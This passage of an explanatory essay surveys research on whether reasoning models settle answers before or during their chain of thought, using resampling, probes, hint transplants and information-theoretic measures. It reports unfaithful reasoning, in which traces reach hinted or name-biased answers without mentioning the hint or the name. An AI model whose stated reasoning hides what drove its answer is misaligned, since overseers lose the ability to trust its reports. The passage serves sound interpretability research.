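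Examples like this support the idea that a trace can justify a decision already made. However, Qwen's decisions were harder to flip with its thinking mode off. On When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 29% of cases with thinking off, compared with 62% with thinking on. If the trace only justified an earlier decision, writing one shouldn't make that decision easier to change. Some of the steering's effect probably passes through the reasoning, although longer outputs also give the steering more tokens to act on.

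### Answers that settle partway through

Other researchers have looked for the point at which an answer becomes stable, and it often comes after the trace has begun. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely the model was to continue with "yes" and with "no" at each token before the verdict. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which its eventual answer had a probability of at least 88% and remained the more likely of the two until the verdict.

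In one study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered simple arithmetic questions using a fixed template for its working. When it had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, it wrote an average of 41 to 54 tokens before the verdict, depending on the wording. It committed to an answer 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict, about 60% of the way through. With the standard wording, the leading answer changed about four times on average along the way. When the model had to say which of two sums was larger, it committed about 31 tokens before the verdict, roughly five tokens into the trace. A rough look at the numbers is often enough to compare two sums, but not to tell whether a total is even.

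Steering the model towards one answer had little effect. At the strongest setting, it moved the balance between "yes" and "no" by an average of 0.115 nats, compared with an average lead of 2.58 nats, and changed no final answers in a small test.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested longer reasoning in three open-weight models on maths, logic and science questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most. Google's Gemma 4 usually reached this point after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The later text often contained doubts and checks that made little difference to the answer.

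The reasoning before that point did matter. On AIME 2025 problems, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in only 61% of runs when Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in its traces up to the key sentence, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it.

Scalena and colleagues left out traces for questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Answers to those questions are the most likely to be settled from the start, so the results don't show how often that happens. The study also sampled several traces per question and compared the confident guesses that the model made and later abandoned. For gpt-oss-20b on 500 competition maths problems, the median overlap between two traces was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical sets of guesses. This gives the view some support, because even when the answer emerges during the trace, the prompt seems to lead different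 traces to many of the same wrong answers first.

### What repeated runs should show

The view predicts that resampling never changes the answer, whether it starts from the prompt or from partway through a trace.

It also makes a prediction that connects the two kinds of evidence. Questions on which a probe is most confident before the trace should be those on which repeated runs agree most. None of these six studies tests this, largely because of how the researchers ran their models:

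| Study | Runs per prompt | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Jo | 21 in each thinking mode | 20 at temperature 0.7, one greedy |
| Cox and colleagues | One | Temperature 0.7 |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | One | Each model's recommended settings |
| Boppana and colleagues | One | Temperature 0.6 or 1 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | One | Greedy |
| Scalena and colleagues | Several | Sampled traces, greedy answers after each cut |

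The studies with the strongest probes ran each prompt once, and a probe's reading before the reasoning trace begins is the same for every resample of that prompt. Greedy decoding can't make up for the missing resamples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that restarting a greedy run from any point in its own trace must reproduce the rest, so getting the same answer each time doesn't show when the model settled on it.

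Jo repeated each prompt, and in six of the ten combinations, two or three of the 20 sampled runs did not recommend walking. Jo attributes this to long reasoning occasionally overriding the model's default answer, "walk". Consistent with this, nine of the ten runs that recommended driving were in thinking mode.

Cox and colleagues reach a similar position by a different method. They replaced the reasoning in correct responses with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they substituted reasoning that implied the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of the answers to the anachronism questions changed. They describe such an answer as one the model forms before the reasoning but that is "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn it.

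Jo looked for the default inside the model with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Jo asked the oracle whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". On activations from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 runs that went on to recommend walking and 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. On activations from unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23.

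Jo reads the five driving runs as evidence that the model leaned towards walking until its reasoning overrode that late in the run. But the oracle's readings come from immediately before the recommendation, by which point the reasoning should already have had its effect. The readings also don't distinguish the runs that recommended walking from those that recommended driving, so the oracle may have detected something other than the coming answer. Before the model had written anything, the oracle answered "walk" for only six of the 16 walking runs. The oracle's answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Jo asked it what answer the model was going to give, it identified "walk" in only two of 16 cases, even when its input included the start of the recommendation. Jo calls these results preliminary.

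The model may have a default answer that it occasionally overrides, but if it does so in even one run out of 20, the prompt makes that answer very likely without settling it. On harder questions, the overrides can't be rare. Voting raised the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament by 13.6 points, so at least 13.6% of its traces departed from the most common answer.

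## The view that the prompt sets the odds and the trace draws the answer

The third view is that the prompt sets the probability of each answer and the trace draws one. This is consistent with both the default answers and the runs that override them. A settled answer is the special case in which one answer has a probability of 100%. When nearly every trace repeats the same mistake, that wrong answer has a high probability.

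On this view, the trace still determines which answer the model gives. Bahuguna found that the answer is almost certain once the trace is finished, so nearly all the randomness comes from generating the trace.

### How the odds move during a trace

In the journey example, the answer 45 had a 60% probability before the trace began. Suppose the first sentence has a 75% chance of setting the problem up correctly and a 25% chance of misreading the timetable. After a correct start, 76% of continuations reach 45, and after the misreading only 12% do. The average is 0.75 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.60, the same as before the sentence. Each further sentence changes the probability again, until the trace ends and the probability of 45 is close to either 0% or 100%.

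The average always works out this way because the probability before a sentence is the average of the probabilities after it, taken over all the sentences that could come next. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. The prompt therefore fixes how much the probability moves in total, measured by adding up its average squared changes over the trace. If a trace that ends in 45 counts as 1 and any other trace counts as 0, this total equals the variance of the result, which is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The first sentence in the example contributes 0.75 × 0.16² + 0.25 × 0.48² = 0.077, about a third of the total. When the prompt already settles the answer, the total is zero.

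### Moving hinted reasoning to an unhinted prompt

Macar and colleagues studied how a change in the prompt shifts these odds. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, training it to imitate the larger model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

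Macar and colleagues then cut that trace after its first sentence, attached the fragment to the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The hinted answer became more common as the fragment grew, usually by small steps. If the hint had made the reasoning absurd, the model should have corrected it when continuing without the hint. If the hint had set the answer directly and the trace had only rationalized it, the fragments should have made little difference until they stated the answer. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Macar and colleagues describe the influence as smooth and cumulative, with no single step that decides the answer.

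They call this nudged reasoning. The term comes from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a July 2025 post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research) that reports an earlier version of the experiment. The post suggests that a sentence favouring one answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without a hint and a 10% chance with one. If a trace offers ten chances for such a sentence, it appears at least once in about 40% of traces without the hint and 65% with it, even though no single step looks odd.

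Hints also seem to affect whether the model corrects itself. DeepSeek's models usually begin a correction with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. The nudges are hard to spot by reading. In informal tests for the post, even leading models that could easily answer the question often accepted the flawed reasoning. But a simple classifier using only word frequencies could tell hinted traces from unhinted ones 65% to 75% of the time.

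However, the gradual rise is partly built into the experiment. Each transplanted trace ended in the hinted answer, so the odds of that answer had to climb towards 100% by its last sentence. Any set of traces chosen for their ending would show a rise on average, with or without a hint. Comparing the transplanted traces with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise the hint caused, but Macar and colleagues don't report this comparison. The closest evidence is that, according to a footnote in the post, the sentences that most raised the odds of the hinted answer tended to be the ones that the hint made more probable.

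Macar and colleagues also chose questions on which the hint worked. They note that hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time.

### How much of a hint's effect passes through the trace

A hint could change the answer by changing the trace, or it could act on the model directly when it gives its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these two routes. For each question, they generated one trace without the hint and one with it, and measured the probability of the hinted answer under different combinations of prompt and trace:

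- The direct effect is the change when the prompt gains the hint but the trace stays the one written without it.
- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays unhinted but the trace is the one written under the hint.

The analysis used only hinted traces that did not mention the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was larger on two for Google's Gemma 3 4B. With other types of hint, the direct effect generally dominated when the prompt gave the answer in a metadata tag, and the indirect effect generally dominated when black squares marked the suggested option.

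The view that the trace draws the answer therefore fits some prompts better than others, because a prompt that gives the answer away comes closer to determining it. A weakness of the measurements is that Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge which traces mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did.

Whether a trace mentions the hint also varies between runs. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. They adapted pass@k to estimate the chance that at least one of k such traces mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models.

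### Sixteen thousand decisions about job interviews

Macar and colleagues also studied the effect of the name on a résumé, which models almost never mention. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé was tried with four names, stereotypical of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They chose this model because its answers varied, ran every prompt 100 times, and kept eight prompts on which the answer was unstable. On these, the model answered "yes" 46.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

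This selection suits the method, since resampling can't show what affects an answer that never changes. But it also means the study can't show how often such prompts produce more than one answer.

They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, 16,000 in all, and resampled each trace once from every sentence. Each resample gives just one "yes" or "no", so they grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the results within each cluster. A cluster's effect is the change in the probability of "yes" after the model writes a sentence of that kind.

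When the model reminded itself that the question was only whether to interview the candidate, its rate of "yes" rose for every résumé, by 1.2 to 7.5 points, presumably because an interview requires less than a job offer. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points. No cluster of similar sentences had an average effect above 7.5 points, so most of the decision depended on the rest of the trace.

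Macar and colleagues write that calling the candidate overqualified pushed the model towards "no". But in their tables, "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the five most favourable clusters for four of the eight résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points. Perhaps the model often follows the remark with an argument for interviewing the candidate anyway.

The names changed how often the model wrote particular sentences. Comparing Black women with white men, Macar and colleagues found that sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to help that group, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, the sentences in a trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. That figure may be too high, because the regression doesn't use resampling and can attribute influence to sentences that only announce a decision. Macar and colleagues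 note that "Therefore, the answer is no" occurs with a "no" decision 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own.

### Swapping traces between models

If the trace draws the answer, another model that reads the same trace should give the same answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using questions about which people disagree. The questions came from three datasets in which 100 people had judged each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the task was to decide whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In αNLI, it was to choose the better of two explanations for a short story.

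Seven open-weight reasoning models each wrote traces for the items, and each model then answered after reading every model's traces, giving a seven-by-seven grid of average scores. Chen, Hu and colleagues scored the accuracy of the top answer, how well the model's ranking of the options matched the human ranking, and the distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares. They calculated how much of the variance within each grid came from the trace and how much from the model reading it. They call the reading model's contribution its prior.

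A grid of two models shows how the calculation works:

| | Trace by model P | Trace by model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Read by P | 70% | 60% |
| Read by Q | 71% | 61% |

The overall average is 65.5%. The two columns average 70.5% and 60.5%, each 5 points from the overall average, so the trace contributes 4 × 5² = 100 over the four cells. The rows average 65% and 66%, so the reader contributes 4 × 0.5² = 1. The residual, which is any variation these two sums don't explain, is zero here, so the trace's share is 100 out of 101, or 99%.

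The results for the real grids, in per cent of the variance:

| Data | Measure | Trace | Reading model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 99.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| MNLI | Ranking | 13.1 | 71.1 | 15.7 |
| MNLI | Distance | 8.7 | 83.3 | 8.1 |
| SNLI | Accuracy | 98.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| SNLI | Ranking | 3.3 | 81.7 | 15.0 |
| SNLI | Distance | 22.2 | 67.7 | 10.1 |
| αNLI | Accuracy | 99.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
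| αNLI | Ranking | 99.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| αNLI | Distance | 15.2 | 76.9 | 7.9 |

The abstract attributes 99% of the variance in accuracy to the trace and more than 80% of the variance in ranking to the reading model's prior. The accuracy figure holds for all three datasets, but the ranking figure holds only for SNLI. αNLI has two options, so ranking them is the same as choosing one, and the trace determines both.

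The shares don't measure how large the differences are. If every gap in the two-model example were a tenth as large, the trace's share would still be 99%. On SNLI, the seven models scored between 75.0% and 77.8% after reading their own traces, so the trace explains nearly all of a very small difference. Averaging over about 1,500 items per set also hides most of the variation that resampling a single item would reveal. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) instead analyses results item by item. About a quarter of the variance, which would include chance variation on individual items, remains unexplained after accounting for the task, the item, the system, the run and the number of tokens.

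The "prior" in the ranking results is a faint preference among options that the model would almost never choose after a finished trace, not the probability that the prompt gives each answer before the trace begins. Chen, Hu and colleagues calculated each option's probability by dividing the model's raw score for its letter by the sum of the scores for all the letters. Scores of 30, 20 and 18 would give 44%, 29% and 26%. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, the same scores give the first option a probability above 99.99%.

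The accuracy result does support the idea that the trace carries the answer, but it depends on the end of the trace. Chen, Hu and colleagues also cut the traces at ten points and made the reading model answer at once. The trace's share of the variance in accuracy was:

| Data | Half the trace | 80% | 90% | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 4.3% | 38.3% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| SNLI | 32.4% | 33.2% | 43.9% | 98.6% |
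| αNLI | 41.7% | 76.2% | 83.5% | 99.4% |

Traces usually end by stating their conclusion, as in "Thus choose A", and the reading model follows it, so the 99% partly measures whether a model can copy a stated answer. Making a model answer halfway through a trace also differs from letting it continue reasoning, which is what Macar and colleagues did. A forced answer shows which answer the model favors at that point, but not which one it would have reached.

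### Whether the split holds in mathematics

The trace would probably also explain almost all the variance in accuracy on maths problems if the models read complete traces, because they could copy the final number. The ranking result has no direct counterpart in maths, since an open-ended question has no fixed list of options to rank. It is harder to say whether the reasoning before the conclusion matters more than the model that reads it.

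Two swapping experiments suggest that the trace matters a lot. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) exchanged traces between languages on school maths problems. Traces in languages with little training data lowered accuracy on prompts in better-covered languages, and traces in better-covered languages could raise accuracy on prompts in the others. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), one model began solving competition maths problems and another finished them. Gemma-3-1B scored 41.8% when it continued a larger Gemma model's traces from an early cut, and 49.9% when it continued them from the middle. Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight times as many parameters as Gemma-3-1B, scored 43.6% from the early cut. Giving the small model more of the trace therefore raised the score by eight points, while replacing the small model with Llama-3.1-8B raised it by less than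 two. These three averages are too few to estimate how much of the variance comes from the trace.

A different experiment shows that a model can solve easy problems without a relevant trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems paired with the reasoning for other problems. The models learned to write irrelevant traces, but they still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations and 82% to 96% of those with five to seven. Their accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen.

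These models had to learn to answer without help from the trace, so a normally trained model may rely on its trace even when it doesn't need to. Still, the results make it implausible that a single figure such as 99% holds for all of mathematics. The trace should matter more as problems get longer.

### Whether the view can be wrong

Any model with fixed weights and sampling settings has an answer distribution for every prompt, so a critic can object that "the prompt sets the odds" is true by definition. The claim would also be true of a program that flips a coin, and no set of repeated runs could refute it. Testing whether the odds form a martingale doesn't help, because that property follows from the rules of probability.

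The objection is correct about the bare statement, but the view also makes claims about how the odds move. If it is right, a hint should shift the odds partway instead of replacing one settled answer with another. The shift should happen through many small choices in the trace and persist in the text after the hint is removed. The transplant experiment could have contradicted any of these claims, although the missing comparison leaves it uncertain how much the hint contributed. The metadata hints that Zaman and Srivastava tested are an example of such a failure, since much of their effect bypassed the trace.

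The martingale property is a real test when applied to a model's beliefs before and after reasoning, because those beliefs don't have to satisfy it. Suppose a model starts 70% confident in "yes" and its confidence after reasoning averages 90%. The rise was predictable, so a rational reasoner would have started at 90%. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's changes of belief can be predicted from its initial belief, and calls this predictability belief entrenchment. A model whose reasoning always made it more confident in its first guess would fail this test, even if its answers varied between runs.

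A reader of the nudged-reasoning post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, raised another objection. Earlier research had found that cutting a trace short often leaves the answer unchanged, which suggests that much of the text has no function. One of the post's writers replied in the comments that a model may use its trace to check a hunch, and that the check is worth making if it changes the answer on perhaps 1% to 10% of similar problems. If a single prompt's answer changed that rarely across runs, 20 runs would include at least one changed answer 88% of the time at a 10% rate, but only 18% of the time at a 1% rate.

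## What agreement and disagreement between traces can prove

The same text always puts a model in the same internal state, so two runs on one prompt are identical until the model samples its first token. If one run gives 45 minutes as its answer and the other gives 50, the difference must have come from a sampled token. A single real disagreement therefore proves that the prompt alone did not determine the answer.

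The argument assumes identical text and identical arithmetic, and in practice neither is guaranteed. Processors round their results, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so the probabilities can differ in their last digits. These differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so even greedy runs can produce different text from that point on. A bigger risk is that a service changes the starting text, for example by adding the time of day to the prompt, or replaces the model between runs.

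### A secret number that no run holds

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies the argument to a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options and to reply only "DONE". Every run that reaches "DONE" has the same text and therefore the same state, so the state can't encode option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When Shkolnikov then asked the open-weight models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B which option they had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten.

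The models' answers were consistent with a secret choice once the text contained one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When Shkolnikov let a model sample a choice and left it in the text, later answers followed it in about 99% of branches. The models' explanations also followed the sampled choice, although that choice was random.

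Shkolnikov uses these results to dispute a study by Luo and colleagues. They asked models at several points in a guessing game what they had chosen, and interpreted the changing replies as changes of belief. Shkolnikov saw similar drift when the text contained no choice, and almost none when it did. This is one researcher's preprint on two models, but the core of the argument follows from how the models work.

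Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had made the same point about the game of twenty questions. If the user asks the model to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They don't report how often this happens.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked about one number, such as "Is it 4?", in 200 separate runs for each number. If a model picked a number in each run and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers would add up to about one. For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, because they nearly always answered "no". Llama-3.1-8B's sum was 0.98, but that doesn't prove it picked a number in each run,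 because a model's probabilities of answering "yes" to the ten questions can add up to about one even if it never picks a number.

Every run is in the same state after reading the prompt, so any difference between their answers must arise later. If every run had answered 7, however, the prompt might already have determined that answer.

### What a probe can predict before the first token

A probe that reads the activations before the trace begins gets the same input in every resample of a prompt, so it gives the same score to runs that will answer "yes" and runs that will answer "no". Its AUC on resamples of a single question would therefore be exactly 0.5.

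High AUCs come from comparing different questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time to half of the questions and 10% of the time to the rest, and a probe detects only which kind of question it has, but does so perfectly. Given a random "yes" response and a random "no" response, the probe ranks them correctly 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and ties 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.90, even though one run in ten gives the less likely answer on every question.

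In this example the AUC equals the strength of the model's leaning, so a very high AUC limits how much the answers can vary. Cox and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.996 on anachronism questions, which would allow about one deviating run in 250 if the model leaned equally strongly on every question. Even without repeated runs, this is good evidence that most of those answers hardly vary. Their AUC of 0.748 on logical deduction is harder to interpret, because the answers might vary a great deal or the probe might be poor.

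### How much of the spread the trace carries

Disagreement shows that sampled tokens made the difference, but some of those tokens might belong to the answer itself. A formula from information theory separates the two sources:

H(A|x) = I(A;T|x) + H(A|x,T)

- x is the prompt, which stays the same in every run.
- A is the final answer and T is the whole trace. Both vary from run to run.
- H(A|x) is the answer entropy for the prompt.
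- H(A|x,T) is the average entropy that remains once the trace is complete and only the answer is missing.
- I(A;T|x) is the mutual information between answer and trace, which is the average number of bits that the finished trace reveals about the answer.

The formula holds for every model because it follows from the definition of mutual information. In the earlier example of a yes/no question with three possible traces, the most probable trace (0.40) leads to "no" 95% of the time, and the other two (0.35 and 0.25) lead to "yes" 90% of the time. The answer entropy is 0.99 bits. Once the trace is known, the remaining entropy is 0.29 bits for the first trace and 0.47 for each of the others. Weighted by the traces' probabilities, this averages 0.40 bits, so the trace accounts for the other 0.59 bits.

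Real traces usually leave much less uncertainty about the answer, because they end by stating their conclusion. In Bahuguna's data, the median gap between the chosen answer and the best alternative corresponds to less than a ten-millionth of a bit of uncertainty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut traces at several points, added a sentence prompting an immediate answer, and sampled eight answers from each cut. Answer entropy fell along the trace and was low at the end, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

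If the trace T almost determines the final answer A to a prompt x, then I(A;T|x) is almost equal to H(A|x), and nearly all of the variation in answers is between traces. This would be true of almost any model that states a conclusion in its trace before answering, so it is little evidence of whether the reasoning affected the answer.

Sometimes the trace concludes one thing and the model answers another. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) puts reasoning models under adversarial pressure and examines the moment when a correct answer first flips. For Qwen3-32B, the trace was still correct in about half of these cases on two question sets, and in 32% on school maths. Such a mismatch does not prove that the answer has any entropy left once the trace is fixed. If a model always answered B after a trace that argued for A, the trace would still determine the answer.

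### A coin toss with reasons attached

Suppose a model must choose between "heads" and "tails". It writes one of the two words at random, with equal odds, and then a paragraph explaining why that side is the better choice. The answer entropy is one bit. The finished trace determines the answer, so the mutual information between trace and answer is also one bit. But all of that information comes from the random first word, not from the reasons that follow it.

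Two other imaginary models have the same answer entropy:

| What the model does | Answer entropy | Carried by the trace | Left open after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a side at random, then justifies it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Calculates, but misreads a number in half of its runs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Writes the same neutral text every time, then picks a side | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The formula can't distinguish the model that tosses a coin from the one that calculates. Dividing the mutual information token by token shows where the bit enters, which is at the first word for the coin toss and at the misreading for the calculation. But a model could also toss a coin halfway through its trace, so to tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it.

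If repeated runs of the same prompt give different final answers, the prompt alone did not settle the answer. But the answers would also differ if the first sampled word settled each one, and nearly the whole trace could then be a justification of an answer already chosen. Experiments that resample from partial traces can measure how often early tokens decide the answer.

The coin toss is also a problem for measures that treat falling uncertainty as useful reasoning. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) defines the utility of a trace as the information it adds about the correct answer, and estimates it from the fall in the model's own uncertainty. When the coin-tossing model writes its first word, its uncertainty falls by a full bit, even in runs where it picks the wrong side. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested whether falling uncertainty accompanies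 a higher probability of the correct answer in sixteen open-weight models. The link was unreliable in models trained only to predict the next token. Further training generally strengthened it, but it could weaken on tasks that were too hard for the model.

A coin toss can also be hidden in words that seem to say nothing. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the possible next tokens into scaffolding, which covers formatting and connectives such as "wait" and "thus", and content, which covers everything else. They prove that the answer entropy can't exceed the sum of four quantities:

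- the randomness in whether a scaffold word comes next
- the randomness in the choice of content words
- a "leakage" term for what the choice of scaffold word passes on to later content
- whatever the sequence of content words leaves open about the answer

Suppose a model chose between "thus" and "wait" at random, then always answered 12 after "thus" and 7 after "wait". Its answers would have one bit of entropy, all from leakage. In one distilled reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) of mutual information between a connective and the first content word after it. That word may not change the final answer, but the result shows that connectives influence what follows.

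### Why twenty traces might agree

Twenty traces will always agree if the prompt determines the answer. They may also agree because many different derivations lead to the same result, or because the sampling settings allow little variation.

The chance that twenty independent traces all reach a given answer is p²⁰, where p is the chance that one trace does:

| Chance that one trace reaches the answer | Chance that all 20 do |
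|---|---|
| 1 (settled) | 100% |
| 0.99 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.004% |

Suppose a researcher initially considers p equally likely to be 1, 0.99 or 0.6. After twenty matching answers, the probabilities become 55%, 45% and 0.002%. The agreement practically rules out 0.6 but barely distinguishes an answer that never varies from one that each trace reaches with 99% probability. It would take about 300 matching traces to favour p = 1 over p = 0.99 by 20 to 1, the same number that the rule of three gives for a 1% bound.

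Agreement between traces is evidence that the model settled on its answer before reasoning only if independent derivations would have given different answers. Agreement on 7 × 8 isn't such evidence, because any competent calculation gives 56. Suppose instead that a problem has 30 steps, and that the model gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices a mistake. A trace would get every step right 55% of the time, and all twenty traces in a set would do so in about one set out of 180,000. If all twenty gave the correct answer, either the answer didn't depend on the steps or the model was catching its mistakes.

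When traces agree on a wrong answer, none of them derived it validly. A shared faulty step could explain the agreement, as it may in the car-wash runs.

Sampling settings can make runs agree even when the model gives substantial probability to several answers. If a single token decided between answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would raise the leading answer's probability to 98.7%. The chance that twenty runs all give that answer would rise from 0.004% to about 76%, with no change in the model. Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect in their guessing game. When they asked one version of GPT-4o whether its number was 7, it answered "yes" in 60.5% of runs at a temperature of 1 and 89.5% at 0.1.

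Excluding unlikely tokens has the same effect. Shkolnikov showed the two open-weight models a factual record and asked yes/no questions about it. Ordinary sampling settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the other cases, repeated runs would always agree, even if the model gave the false answer some probability. Where the false answer remained possible, about one sampled response in five was false, although the models mostly preferred the true answer. So a model's sampled answers can disagree even when its preference is stable, and its preferences have to be measured from its probabilities before sampling.

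### Tests that separate the causes

Repeated runs from the prompt can't distinguish all of these causes, so researchers combine them with other tests. The three views predict different results:

| Test | The prompt settles the answer | The path decides the answer | The prompt sets the odds, and the trace draws the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample many more traces at temperature 1 | All still agree | Answers scatter where derivations can go wrong | Each answer keeps a stable share |
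| Ask for the answer without a trace | Same answer | Answers often change or scatter | The favoured answer may survive, but its share shifts |
| Resample from partial traces | Same answer from every cut | Odds change at the steps that matter | Odds start at the prompt's shares and move towards 0% or 100% |
| Put a mistake in the trace | The original answer returns | The answer follows the mistake | The answer follows more often if the prompt favoured it weakly |
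| Read the activations before the trace | They predict the answer in every run | They predict little | They predict each answer's share over repeated runs |

The path view and the odds view share many predictions. They differ mainly in how much the prompt reveals before the first token.

Comparing a model's answers with and without a trace can show whether reasoning produces their agreement. If the answers vary when the model must reply at once but agree when it may reason first, the reasoning produced the agreement. If they agree in both conditions, the trace may have been unnecessary, though the model might also be able to reach the same answer either directly or by reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without thinking on requests that they should either fulfil or refuse. The decision was the same in both conditions for 70% to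 97% of prompts. This is consistent with the models having settled most decisions before thinking, but some requests are so clear-cut that any amount of thought would lead to the same decision.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines the stability of a partial trace as the share of continuations sampled from it that reach the same answer as the original trace. If the answer were settled from the start, stability would be 100% throughout. Correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, and the paper concludes that models can settle on a wrong answer very early. But *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) finds that correct and wrong answers differ enough in how they persist to help choose among sampled answers. Both findings could be true, because an average difference allows many exceptions.

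Entropy alone isn't enough to track these changes. If 80% of continuations from one cut give 12 and the rest give 18, and the shares are reversed at a later cut, the entropy is 0.72 bits both times although the leading answer has changed. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows the probability of every answer. Across sixteen models and four benchmarks, it reports traces with similar entropy profiles whose answer probabilities moved differently. Some wrong traces never favoured the correct answer, while others favoured it only at first.

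The effect of changing a trace depends heavily on whether the trace states its answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school maths problems with errors introduced into the last third. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 points. When Garcia first deleted the line that stated the answer and kept all the reasoning, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line, which reduced the accuracy of models with 7 billion parameters to nearly zero. Larger models followed the wrong line less often. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only about 1%.

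A model that copies the last line of a finished trace may still have needed the reasoning to write that line. When Garcia tested models while they were generating their own traces, fewer than 5% of the answers were determined early.

Stated answers can also make a trace look more useful than it is when another model reads it. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), models read progressively longer portions of another model's traces and answered after each one. On AIME problems, 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. This pattern was weaker on two other benchmarks. Papamichalis and Ruane estimate that restated answers account for between a quarter and a half of a model's accuracy when it reads its traces back.

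**Testing whether the answer comes before the reasoning.** *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model distilled for medical questions chooses its answer before it reasons. If it does, it should give that option a high probability before writing anything, settle on it early, and show no large drops in that probability along the way. The results pointed the other way. The test used only one greedy trace per question, so it tracks probabilities within a single trace and doesn't measure how much final answers vary.

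*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) masks some of the model's attention connections to earlier text and measures how much the answer distribution changes. This can help separate the prompt's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace.

All of these tests need checking on a model whose answer is known to be fixed before it reasons. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) builds such a model. The prompts give the model the correct answer and ask it to write plausible reasoning before repeating that answer. The model learns from ordinary traces, so its reasoning should look genuine. If a test found that this model's trace determined its answer, it would be measuring something other than the trace's influence.

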